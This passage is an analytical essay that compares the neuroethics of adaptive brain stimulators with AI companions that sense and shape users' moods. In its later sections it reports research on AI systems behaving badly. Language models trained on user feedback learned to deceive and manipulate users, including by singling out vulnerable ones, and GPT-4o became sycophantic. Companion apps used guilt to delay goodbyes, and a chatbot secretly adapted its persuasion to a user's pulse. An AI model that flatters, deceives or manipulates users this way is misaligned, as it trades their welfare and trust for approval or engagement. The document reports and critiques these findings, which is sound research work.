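The critics are right about the literature, which is mostly opinion and review. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, found 77 papers, of which 65 were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews, ten were interview studies, and two contained quantitative data. *Deep brain stimulation enhances control and restores valued personality characteristics* goes further than the critics by disputing that patients treated for movement symptoms lose control at all.

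The objection is much weaker against sudden changes in mood, because recovery is a poor explanation when a patient's mood rises and falls as clinicians switch a contact on and off. It remains doubtful whether stimulation itself causes lasting changes in what a person is like.

Pugh and colleagues doubt that better trials would settle the question. Researchers can compare the same patient with the stimulator on and off. If the personality changes while the symptoms stay the same, the current is probably responsible. If the symptoms improve and the personality stays the same, the patient can recover without a change in personality. But if both change together, as existing reports often describe, either the current or the recovery could have changed the personality. For example, with the stimulator off, Adrian lost both his taste for Johnny Cash and his new self-confidence, so the taste could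 have come from the current or from feeling better.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a second group of patients who had been just as ill and had recovered just as well without stimulation. Such patients are hard to find because doctors often use DBS only after other treatments have failed. A more practical test uses newer electrodes that can steer the current. If the personality change fades when doctors redirect the current, and the symptoms stay under control, the change was probably a side effect of stimulating neighbouring tissue.

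Pugh and colleagues add that the cause of a disturbing change matters less than it seems, because the change is disturbing whether it comes from the current or from getting well, and because most of these patients have no comparable treatment to switch to. This is a fair point about whether to offer DBS, but it is less convincing once a patient has a stimulator. If a man's new temper comes from the current, his doctor should try other settings. If it comes from the strain of no longer being an invalid, he and his wife may need counselling instead.

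### Whether closing the loop takes the person out of it

Questions of agency become harder when a stimulator adjusts itself. The philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues worry that closed-loop devices may leave the person out of the control loop. They are most concerned about psychiatric devices, because people normally think they have some conscious control over how they respond to events. Someone with such a device who calms down after an argument may have done so through her own reasoning or because the device delivered more current.

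People can more easily tell a stimulator's effects from their own feelings when its setting is fixed. One of Gilbert's patients set off on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away, on a day when clinicians had turned up her stimulator. She knew that she wasn't herself, but she also knew why and that someone could fix it, whereas the effects of drugs "creep up on you". A person with an adaptive device would have no appointment they could trace such a change to. The UCSF patient with depression could not feel her bursts of stimulation, so she could not tell which of her better moments had followed one.

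In *Modulating Agency*, Brown (2019) notes that some people with stimulators for depression or OCD already have trouble telling their own actions from side effects. Brown's dissertation builds on the relational account of agency that Goering and colleagues propose. On this account, even people without implants do not act entirely alone. Friends and relatives help them notice their moods, stick to plans and calm down, though other people can also get in the way. A stimulator can similarly support or burden a person's agency, depending on how the person and the device work together. Brown thinks users can learn to do this well, for example by finding out which trade-offs between symptoms and side effects they can live with.

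The comparison with a friend is only partly helpful, because a friend who steps in can explain why and will sometimes accept that it was a bad idea. A device that stimulates whenever gamma crosses a threshold cannot give its user a reason, so somebody else has to. Brown therefore thinks the design of the recording, the signal classification and the rule that triggers stimulation matters more than whether the user is "in" or "out" of the loop. Engineers, doctors and companies make decisions about each of these, such as the UCSF team's daily cap on bursts.

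### Handing the job to the machine

Automation can also free people from managing an illness. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, compare two designs for epilepsy. One detects a rising risk of seizure and stimulates without telling the patient. The other shows a traffic light, so that someone who sees yellow or red can get off a bicycle or climb down from a ladder. The traffic light gives patients more knowledge and more choices, but it also makes them responsible for responding safely every time. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite interviews in which people's acceptance of such systems depended on whether the systems disrupted daily routines, and they suggest that some patients might prefer to delegate to the device.

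Delegating a task can be an exercise of agency, as when someone sets up automatic payments to avoid thinking about bills. Stimulators can also require a lot of attention. All the patients in the depression interviews reported trouble with recharging, and some of Gilbert's patients checked their batteries obsessively. A patient who controls the current can still lose control of their life, as Portenoy's patient did.

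How much control a patient delegates depends on the device. Kellmeyer and colleagues ascribe no autonomy to a device that, like a thermostat, responds at a fixed threshold. They ascribe some to a system that learns from the patient's brain activity and behaves in ways its engineers cannot fully predict, and they worry that the patient's autonomy may shrink as the system's grows. Most stimulators described so far work much like the thermostat, so a patient who delegates to one knows roughly what it will do next month. That is harder to know with a system that changes its own rule.

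### People who live with closed-loop devices

The best evidence on daily life with a closed-loop stimulator comes from epilepsy. Tobias Haeusermann and colleagues spent two years following 12 patients with the responsive epilepsy implant and their family caregivers, sitting in on clinic visits and conducting long interviews. According to *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021), the participants generally did not attribute any change in personality or self-perception to the device.

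The implant did change how patients thought about epilepsy. It stores recordings of brain activity, and looking at these together gave patients and doctors a shared vocabulary for the illness. Patients who had known about their seizures only from memory and other people's reports could now see recordings of them on a screen.

These results count against the idea that any closed loop in the brain disturbs the self. They say less about a closed loop for mood. As Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) reports, the researchers themselves pointed out that the epilepsy device lacks functions that developers envision for future devices, such as deliberately altering behaviour to treat a psychiatric disorder. Twelve people are also too few to rule out an uncommon effect. If one patient in ten felt changed by the implant, the chance that a random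 group of 12 would include no such patient is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

or more than one in four.

A different implant warned patients of seizures and left the response to them. *Embodiment and Estrangement* covers six people who tried it. One felt more in control and could "push on", and another gained the confidence to do things they would not normally have done. But a third said the device made them feel they had no control. This person had coped until then by pretending that the epilepsy didn't exist, which the warnings must have made difficult. *Narrative Devices* notes that the investigators counted only two of the six as having had a change in their sense of self, and argues that they took too narrow a view of how such information can affect identity.

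### How much control patients want

Patients disagree about how much control they want. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review, describes a study in which Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with open-loop stimulators about a closed-loop device that their own brain activity would control. Some welcomed the idea, and others were ambivalent or opposed. Some expected to express themselves better, while others feared the device would distort their sense of self. They also worried that other people would hold the device responsible for what they did or said. Some already had a similar problem at home, where relatives responded to any complaint by telling them to get their settings adjusted.

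None of the 15 had used the device they were judging, and people often change their minds about a technology after living with it. Still, such wide disagreement among so few people suggests that no single level of control will suit everyone. A workable compromise might be a device that acts on its own by default but lets the patient see what it has done and switch to a fixed setting. Some devices already offer part of this, including those in the gamma-guided Parkinson's trial and Ed Mowery's pain implant.

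The freedom to switch off a stimulator matters even when the device works. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, mention a patient with tremor who sometimes preferred not to use stimulation because using it would bring the next battery operation closer. An engineer who judged the device by tremor alone would have counted that choice as a failure.

### What clinical studies report about ethics

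Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices, published between 2000 and November 2023, to see how often researchers discuss ethical issues. They looked for issues that the studies explicitly called ethical and for those raised without that label.

| What the studies reported | Number of studies (of 66) |
|---|---|
| A dedicated assessment of ethics | 1 |
| Effects on core aspects of identity | 0 |
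| How patients reached their decision to consent | 5 |
| Measures specifically about patient privacy | 6 |
| Quality of life before treatment | 9 |
| Quality of life after treatment | 15 |
| Reports from patients or families | 41 |
| Adverse effects | 56 |

When the studies did mention ethics, they mostly stated that a review board had approved them. None of the 66 explicitly discussed cognitive liberty, meaning a person's control over their own mental processes. Reports from patients or families appeared in 41 studies, but many of those reports concerned seizures, side effects or how well people tolerated the system. Three studies reported that stimulation had no effect on mood, and one reported a slight decline.

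The single study in the top row makes the review look more damning than it is. Medical journals give authors little room, and researchers may publish ethical work elsewhere, as Haeusermann's team did. The review also includes hardly any psychiatry. It lists 20 studies of DBS for movement disorders, and most of the rest concern epilepsy. Its only depression study used brain-scan neurofeedback, and it omits the UCSF depression case, which was published within the review's date range.

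The gap in quality-of-life data is harder to excuse. Of the 66 studies, 57 did not report measuring quality of life beforehand, and without that measurement a study cannot show that its device improved it. In neuroethics, 65 of 77 papers contain no new data. A short interview before and after each trial, with the patient and with someone who knows them well, would help fill both gaps at little cost.

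### Consent under stimulation

A patient who has brain tissue removed has to consent only once, and the result is permanent. *Patient experiences of resection versus responsive neurostimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy* (Haeusermann, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that people who had chosen this surgery emphasized permanent loss when they talked about risk. Doctors can adjust a stimulator or switch it off, but the patient has to keep deciding whether to continue, usually while receiving stimulation.

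Pugh and colleagues compare stimulation with taking pills. A drug wears off, so people regularly experience life with less of it, and they often decide whether to take the next dose when the effect of the last one is weak. A stimulator runs until someone stops it. If it has made a patient more impulsive or less inclined to worry, the patient decides whether that is a problem while under its influence. The change in judgement can therefore sustain itself without anyone choosing it.

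Conventional stimulator batteries last two to five years, according to Brown, and the patient must then agree to a small operation to replace them. This has had the accidental benefit of making patients decide again about their treatment. Adaptive stimulators may need fewer replacements because they use less current. That is good for patients in almost every way, but clinics that used the operation to review consent will have to schedule that conversation themselves.

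An adaptive device can also make it less clear what the patient agreed to. A patient can try a fixed setting in the clinic and consent to something they have felt. With a threshold rule, they consent to a range of currents and a condition for moving between them. If the system learns, even its engineers cannot say exactly what it will do in a year. Klein's participants found the risks of a closed-loop device hard to grasp, and were even more worried about people with cognitive impairments. It would make sense to ask for consent again whenever the rule changes, as a doctor would before prescribing a different drug.

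It can also help to ask before the operation. A patient could write down which changes they would want someone to reverse, such as reckless spending or indifference to their family, and whose word the doctor should take if the patient sees no problem. Such a statement would have been useful to the Brisbane wives whose husbands resisted having their settings lowered. It should not bind the patient absolutely, because someone depressed since childhood can't easily predict what they will care about when they are well, and may no longer agree with what they wrote. But it gives the doctor a reason to stop and ask again, preferably at more than one setting.

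Clinical studies seldom describe conversations like these. Haag and colleagues found five that gave any account of how patients reached their decision. In one, the discussion of the device and its alternatives lasted ten months before surgery. Another tested patients' capacity to decide and excluded some based on the results.

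## AI companions that sense and shape mood

An AI companion can run the same kind of loop as an adaptive stimulator, using words, sounds or images instead of electrical current. *Artificial Intelligence for Emotion Regulation at Work* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) divides such a system into three stages. In the sensing stage, a watch, phone or microphone collects data. In the mapping stage, a model uses the data to estimate the user's state, and this estimate is the signal *y*. In the acting stage, the system responds with an action *u*, such as a breathing exercise.

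A workplace system can sense one person's emotions to help someone else. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, software detects that a customer is angry and makes the customer's voice sound gentler to the employee. The aims they discuss include productivity and health, so an employer might choose a different target than an employee would.

### Systems that respond to the body

A true physiological loop reads a bodily signal and acts to change it. *EarStreAM* (2026) describes a demonstration of one for office workers. Sensors in the ear measure heart rate and heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which tends to fall when people are stressed. When the readings suggest raised stress, a language model writes a guided meditation, and the system adapts it as the readings change. Solomon (2025), in *A Path Towards Wearable Affective General Intelligence*, built a soft electronic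 skin patch and used it to demonstrate closed-loop changes in emotion. Virtual, holographic or conversational agents delivered the interventions, which were heat, images and binaural beats (a slightly different tone in each ear). These demonstrations show that such loops can run, but they don't establish that people live better with them.

Other systems use bodily data more loosely, as background for a conversation. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh et al., 2026) connects a chatbot to the Oura Ring, a smart ring that records sleep, heart rate and activity and supplies about 160 measurements a day. Software compares data from the day before each conversation with the user's average and describes each change of at least 5% in a plain statement. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then drafts a cautious interpretation, which the chatbot uses when it talks to the user. The chatbot suggests one exercise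 at a time from a list of 48 taken from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for coping with distress. It is instructed to give priority to the user's account when that conflicts with the ring's data. The system has no target heart rate, so it is not a physiological loop in the strict sense.

All of these are research systems, and the nearest commercial products are simpler. Garmin's watches, for example, calculate a stress score from the heartbeat and can suggest a breathing exercise when the score is high. This is a kind of loop, but it uses a fixed prompt instead of a companion.

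### How well a wearable detects emotion

Published accuracy figures for the mapping stage can be high, but none of the studies in a 2026 review tested its method on a completely independent dataset. *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* (Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 studies that used heart signals or the skin's electrical conductance. Many used DREAMER, a dataset in which 23 people watched 18 film clips. One team used it to classify arousal (how calm or excited a person is) with 98% accuracy, while another managed 83%, but the figures are hard to compare because teams divided the data differently.

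A companion's task is also harder than the one in these studies. Laboratory researchers often label a person's emotion according to the stimulus, so someone watching a funny film is counted as amused. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) points out that a model trained on such labels may learn to recognize the stimulus instead of the feeling.

Kunc and colleagues ran a stricter test with smartwatches in daily life. An app asked 24 people whether they had felt an intense emotion at a particular moment, and collected 3,066 answers, about half of them yes. The researchers then tested whether a model could predict each answer from ten seconds of pulse data. They had first trained the model on more than two million unlabelled recordings from other people. To check that it had learned something about the body, they also tested whether it could detect physical activity.

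The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Treadmill or seated, in the laboratory | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Moving or still, in daily life | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Intense emotion, in a person new to the model | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Intense emotion, after training on that person's earlier days | 0.54 | 0.49 |

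The watch could detect whether people were moving but could hardly detect whether they were upset or elated. Training on a person's own data improved detection by a statistically significant amount, but not enough to guide a companion. The test may have been unusually hard, because the app sent many of its questions when an earlier detector had flagged a possible intense emotion. Some of the "no" answers therefore came from moments when people showed physical signs of emotion without feeling emotional, which would also happen often with a companion.

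Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, tested Garmin's stress score on a much larger group. For three months, 781 students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch and rated their stress several times a day on a seven-point scale. When a student's rating rose by one point, the watch's score rose by about half a point out of 100. The standardized association was 0.026. Squared, that is

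0.026² ≈ 0.0007

so changes in how stressed a student felt accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the changes in the score. For a substantial number of students, the relationship ran the other way. The watch did better on sleep, where the association between hours recorded and reported quality was 0.26. For stress, it came nowhere near the UCSF patient's detector, which her team had tuned to her alone.

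The watch's heart-rate algorithm may measure something other than what students mean by "stress", and Siepe and colleagues do not conclude that the watch is broken. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, includes a study in which Garmin's stress score was associated with positive moods of moderate and high intensity, but not with agitated negative ones. A controller that kept this score low might do so by making its user less enthusiastic.

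In *Investigating the Use of Physiological and Behavioral Signals*, Dongre (2026) trained a stress model on a public dataset of 15 people who were stressed by giving a speech and doing arithmetic in front of a panel. The model was right 85% of the time on people outside its training data. Dongre then gave smartwatches to eight doctoral students for a working day of four to five hours. In the evening, a chatbot used the model's output to tell each student how stressed they had been and invited them to talk about it.

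The model classified six of the eight students as stressed, but a questionnaire classified only two that way. The model was right about four students, while labeling all eight "not stressed" would have been correct for six.

Part of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire. Dongre subtracted the morning's answers from the evening's, so a student who was tense all day but no worse by evening could count as not stressed. Even so, some students were surprised by a result that contradicted their own view of the day. A stimulator that makes a false detection gives the patient a little unnecessary current, whereas a companion that does so tells users something false about themselves, which they may believe.

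### When a detection calls for help

Even when a system correctly detects someone's state, the person may not want it to intervene. *Affective Agent* (2026) describes a small language model that runs on a wearable and chooses interventions. The paper notes that a raised heart rate may come from exercise, a deadline or coffee, and that a badly timed reminder to breathe can break someone's concentration.

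Dongre and a colleague used themselves as subjects to measure how often they wanted help. For 22 days they wore smartwatches that flagged possible stress, and they recorded what was happening each time. They could then take the problem to a chatbot based on GPT-4. They logged 98 events (43 negative, 30 neutral and 25 positive) and wanted help with 22 of them.

Even if a device could tell good excitement from bad, stepping in at every negative event would have been unwelcome more than half the time, because only 20 of the 43 led to a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers saw no need for help when they were hungry or rushing for a flight. One researcher used the chatbot straight after an event and did so 16 times, while the other waited until evening and used it 6 times. Some problems had probably resolved themselves by then, but a comparison of two people using different chatbots cannot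 establish that the delay made the difference.

These numbers, like the UCSF patient's untreated detections, raise the question of whether timing an intervention by the signal adds anything. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study that tested this. Employees completed more stress exercises when sensors triggered the prompts than when the prompts followed a schedule. The sensors succeeded by that measure, but they did not reduce stress significantly more than the schedule did.

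*Affective Agent* tries to improve on fixed rules by recording the outcome of each intervention and using it to choose the next one. What the system learns depends on how a good outcome is defined. If a user accepting a prompt counts as a good outcome, the system may learn which prompts users are most likely to accept.

### Do users do better when a chatbot knows about their body?

Shimgekar and colleagues compared their ring-connected chatbot with one that remembered only past conversations. Sixty adults from a university community, 30 with each version, had a conversation every other day for four weeks. None had reported a clinical diagnosis or substantial psychological distress. The main measure was the Perceived Stress Scale, which runs from 0 to 40.

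| | With ring data | Conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress at the start | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Perceived stress after 12 sessions | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Praised the chatbot's personalization | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Said they now reflected differently on stress | 69.0% | 46.4% |

Stress fell by 14.2% in the first group and 3.6% in the second. In a model using all the readings, the difference between the groups was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 points in favour of the ring to 0.1 against it. The result is promising but not statistically significant, and the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

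The study was also not randomized. People chose a group partly by answering one of two flyers, and the flyer for the ring group offered a chance to try a smart ring. That group started with somewhat higher stress, so part of its improvement may reflect the tendency of high scores to fall when measured again. Both groups felt better and calmer after a conversation than before it, by similar amounts. The immediate benefit may therefore come from reflecting on a problem and getting a suggestion, with or without ring data.

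Heart rate averaged about 76 beats a minute during conversations with the chatbot and about 80 in the hours before and after. People usually sit still to type, which could explain the difference, so Shimgekar and colleagues are right not to credit the chatbot.

The conversations show how bodily data can change how a chatbot explains a person's feelings to them. One participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days. The chatbot replied that their body showed signs of stress and less recovery, so it made sense that their mindset felt fragile. The participant explained that they had spent their energy travelling with their partner. The ring had correctly recorded more activity, and the reply may well have comforted the participant. But the ring could not establish that poor recovery had caused the self-blame, and citing sensor data can make such a guess seem better supported than it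 is.

This trial offers no evidence of drift, since stress did not worsen while another measure improved. It also offers no evidence about dependence, because its questionnaires covered only stress, mood and the experience of using the chatbot.

The thesis behind the University of Ottawa's UbiMyTherapist, *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, reports another comparison, in which 24 people tried four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. These ranged from the plain model to a full prototype with wearable-based emotion estimates, the user's history and material from cognitive behavioural therapy. Adding this context improved ratings of empathy, personalization and how much the chatbot talked like a therapist. Such ratings matter because people will not use a companion they dislike, but people can also rate a chatbot well when it does not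 help them. Dongre's students gave their chatbot a respectable 3.63 out of 5 for empathy, although it sometimes switched to Spanish and had misjudged half of them.

### The same data in the service of persuasion

A companion can use a bodily signal for a purpose the user did not choose. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets to argue with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. Each person picked opinions they held, and the chatbot took the other side. In some conversations, the model secretly received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose its tone accordingly.

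Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, participants' opinion ratings shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and the conversations were slightly shorter.

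The experimenters told participants about the sensing halfway through. The advantage in rated persuasiveness then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure may protect people, but it always came before the third conversation, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the change. The effect on opinions did not clearly shrink, so people may become more suspicious of a persuader without becoming harder to persuade.

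Wei and colleagues changed two things at once, because the conversations without sensing lacked both the data and the instruction to adapt. In preliminary tests, judges saw adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. The data clearly changed what the chatbot wrote, but this doesn't show that the chatbot identified anyone's emotions correctly. A better control would give the model the same instruction with another person's heart rate, much as one of PReSiDio's arms may use a sham biomarker. If the other person's data worked equally well, the advantage would come from the bolder style that having data prompted.

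The experiment shows that a sensor people might accept for their own benefit can also help someone else influence them. It did not measure welfare, and changing one's mind about social media is not a harm.

### How training on approval can reward pleasing

Most companions do not read the body at all, and much of their loop runs through training.

Training on approval typically starts with people rating a model's replies or choosing between two. The developer may use these judgements directly or first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. An algorithm then adjusts the companion so that replies with high scores become more likely. The adjusted companion talks to the next set of users, and the process repeats.

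Suppose a user who is furious with a friend asks whether to end the friendship. A reply that agrees gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time. A reply that asks about the friend's side gets one 60% of the time. A month later, 20% of those who got the agreeing reply are glad of the advice, compared with 50% of those who got the questioning one. Let *p* be the share of replies that simply agree. Then

approval = 0.6 + 0.2*p*

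benefit = 0.5 − 0.3*p*

If the model starts out agreeing with users half the time, approval is 70% and benefit is 35%. Training measures only approval, and can raise it only by making the model agree more often. By the time the model always agrees, approval has risen to 80% and benefit has fallen to 20%, even though nobody designed the model to flatter and every thumbs-up was sincere.

The numbers are invented, and in many conversations the helpful reply is also the one users prefer. The example shows only that approval and benefit can diverge whenever a pleasing reply is available and its harms appear after the user has rated it.

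In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the therapy setting, a model encouraged a user with a history of drug addiction to take the drug again. In the booking setting, a model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

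More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This earns more reward because a model that can tell the groups apart can get approval from both, while one that treats everyone alike must trade the approval of the 2% against that of the 98%. An average over all conversations could therefore look excellent even if a small group of users fared badly.

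These users were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often real users would do so. It does show drift in a controlled setting, since the score rose while the simulated person's interests suffered. It also shows that the model can find the people it can influence from their words alone, without access to their bodies.

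A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

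Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and a live comparison with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation specifically measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. As in the case of the man in Tübingen, the ratings were good but an experienced observer had doubts.

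The episode is good evidence that what users approve of can differ from what a developer wants, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence about welfare, because OpenAI's account includes no measurements of how users fared. The account also cannot separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of other changes in the same update.

### Goodbyes and continued use

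Some companions seem to work towards continued use, whether or not anyone trained them to. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 farewells that users had sent to six popular companion apps. In about two out of five cases, the companion replied with a tactic that might delay the user, such as making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though it were physically holding them back. One of the six, an app designed for well-being, showed no such behaviour, so companion apps evidently don't have to respond this way.

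De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and then tried to say goodbye. An audit of real conversations cannot show this, because users who stay may differ from those who leave. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral reply. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. Some people stayed to object to how the companion had spoken to them.

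This is perhaps the clearest experimental evidence of drift in a companion's signal. The tactics make people stay longer, but not because their experience is better. The amounts of time were small, however, and the experiments do not show that people became dependent. The tactics also made people say they were more likely to abandon the app. A company that measured only session length would miss that effect, while one that measured use over a year might discover it and drop the tactics for commercial reasons.

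### Benefits in mood and loneliness

There is also good evidence that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different activities and measured their loneliness before and after. Talking to a companion reduced it about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

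Because the experiments assigned people at random, the short-term effect is probably real. Its consequences for a lonely person over a year are harder to judge. A companion that relieves loneliness each evening might give someone the confidence to see friends, or it might remove the discomfort that would have prompted them to go out.

The strongest clinical result comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) assigned 210 people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either use Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen significantly more in the Therabot group, and among those in the group with depression they fell by about half over the study. Therabot users also reported a bond with the chatbot comparable to the one patients report with human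 therapists.

The outcome was a clinical symptom scale, so this is evidence that users benefited, not only that they approved. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can exaggerate the difference. The researchers also trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose and monitored its messages for safety, so the result does not carry over to a companion that a company has tuned for ratings. It does show that a strong attachment to a chatbot is not in itself a sign of harm.

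Findings in the wider literature are similar. Shimgekar and colleagues cite meta-analyses of randomized trials that find modest to moderate mental health benefits from conversational agents, and larger benefits from those that generate their own replies. They also note that the estimated benefits of digital stress programmes shrink considerably when corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

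### Heavy use and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied whether the same technology makes people lonelier or more dependent. Their paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combined a randomized trial with an automated analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon, and a small number of users had a large share of them. Averaging over all users would therefore obscure what happens to the people most likely to be affected.

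*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one kind of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

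People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. This result attracted the most attention, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic while participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk more, or something else, such as a bad month at work, may cause both. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps but does not remove the problem.

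The randomized comparisons were more mixed. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on no set topic, but tended to make them less dependent. This complicates the common worry that intimacy makes people dependent. Someone who uses a chatbot all day for practical questions may rely on it more than someone who tells it about a divorce. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether any group would have done better without one.

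Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing what distinguishes a companion from a tool. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they ran randomized trials, some of them a month long, with 3,532 people. They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user by using a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction. They adjusted the strength of relationship-seeking by adding more or less of the pattern, much as a clinician adjusts a current.

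Models set to seek a relationship moderately were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while stronger settings put people off. A company that tuned this behavior by users' reactions would therefore settle on a moderate setting, which might not look extreme to anyone. Over the longer trials, people showed signs of lasting attachment, but extensive use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

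Because the researchers controlled the dose, this is better evidence of cause than the correlation between heavy use and loneliness. It suggests a mild form of drift, in which attachment grows while welfare stays the same. It does not show that the companion made people worse off, and a month is short compared with the years that some people spend with one. Attachment also differs from dependence. A person can miss a companion for a few days without harm, as they might miss a television series. Dependence would mean, for instance, that the person could no longer sleep, work or calm down when the companion was unavailable.

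## Which safeguards carry over from stimulators to companions

Doctors can find out how much a patient relies on a stimulator by switching it off for a while. The same test would help to tell dependence on an AI companion from ordinary attachment, and it is one of several safeguards that companions could borrow from stimulation. But engineers and doctors developed these safeguards for an implant whose current they can measure and limit, so how well they would work for companions depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

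### How far the comparison holds

Stimulators and mood-adaptive companions both act on a proxy for how someone is doing. Both can also affect the judgement the person would use to evaluate them. A hypomanic patient may like the setting that made him hypomanic, and a user may rate a companion highly because it has spent the past hour agreeing with them. Both keep responding to the results of their last action, so a small error can build up over months without any single step looking wrong. Little of what follows applies to a chatbot that keeps no memory and whose developer ignores users' reactions, because it has no such feedback loop.

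The controllers are very different. An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease follows a rule of a few lines and changes one number. Between 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps, in steps of 0.1, it has 11 settings, and a clinician could try them all in an afternoon. Suppose a companion writes a 50-word reply and has only two reasonable options for each word. It then chooses among

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1,100,000,000,000,000

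replies. Its way of choosing comes from training and not from a rule that someone wrote down, so nobody can check the rule in advance either.

Electrical stimulation changes a person's mood without giving them a reason for the change, whereas a companion can give reasons. If a user feels worthless because a friend cancelled dinner, the companion can point out that the friend's child was ill, and the user can decide whether that explains it. This is probably the biggest difference in the companion's favour. But a companion can also influence users without giving them anything to assess, for example by making them feel guilty for saying goodbye or by adjusting its tone to a secretly recorded pulse. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the user were told honestly how it worked. The reminder about the sick child would pass, but a company could hardly expect its companion's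 messages about being lonely to keep working once users were told that their purpose was to keep them online.

A companion requires no surgery, and a user can quit by deleting an app. That limits the harm, because many people will drop a product that makes them miserable, but the option to quit protects users least once they feel they can't do without the companion. Easy entry is also a risk, because a companion may accept anyone who signs up, including someone in the middle of a manic episode. Doctors turn away some candidates for stimulators, and the UCSF bipolar trial excludes people with recent mania.

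Most companion users also have no clinician who follows them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped OpenAI define unhealthy attachment and decide how ChatGPT should respond to it. That may improve the typical reply, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing that a particular user has stopped sleeping. Stimulator makers also have commercial interests, and Medtronic paid for the main trial of its own device, but a doctor controls the patient's settings. A companion company that sells subscriptions or advertising needs people to come back, and it controls the settings itself.

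### Friends and books

Perhaps a companion is much more like a friend or a book than an implant. Novels change how people feel, sometimes for weeks, and friends notice a bad mood and adjust what they say. Yet nobody limits how much fiction people read each day, or asks a friend to stay away for a month to check for dependence. The comparison has some experimental support, since talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Safeguards meant for brain surgery could burden many people who are only chatting.

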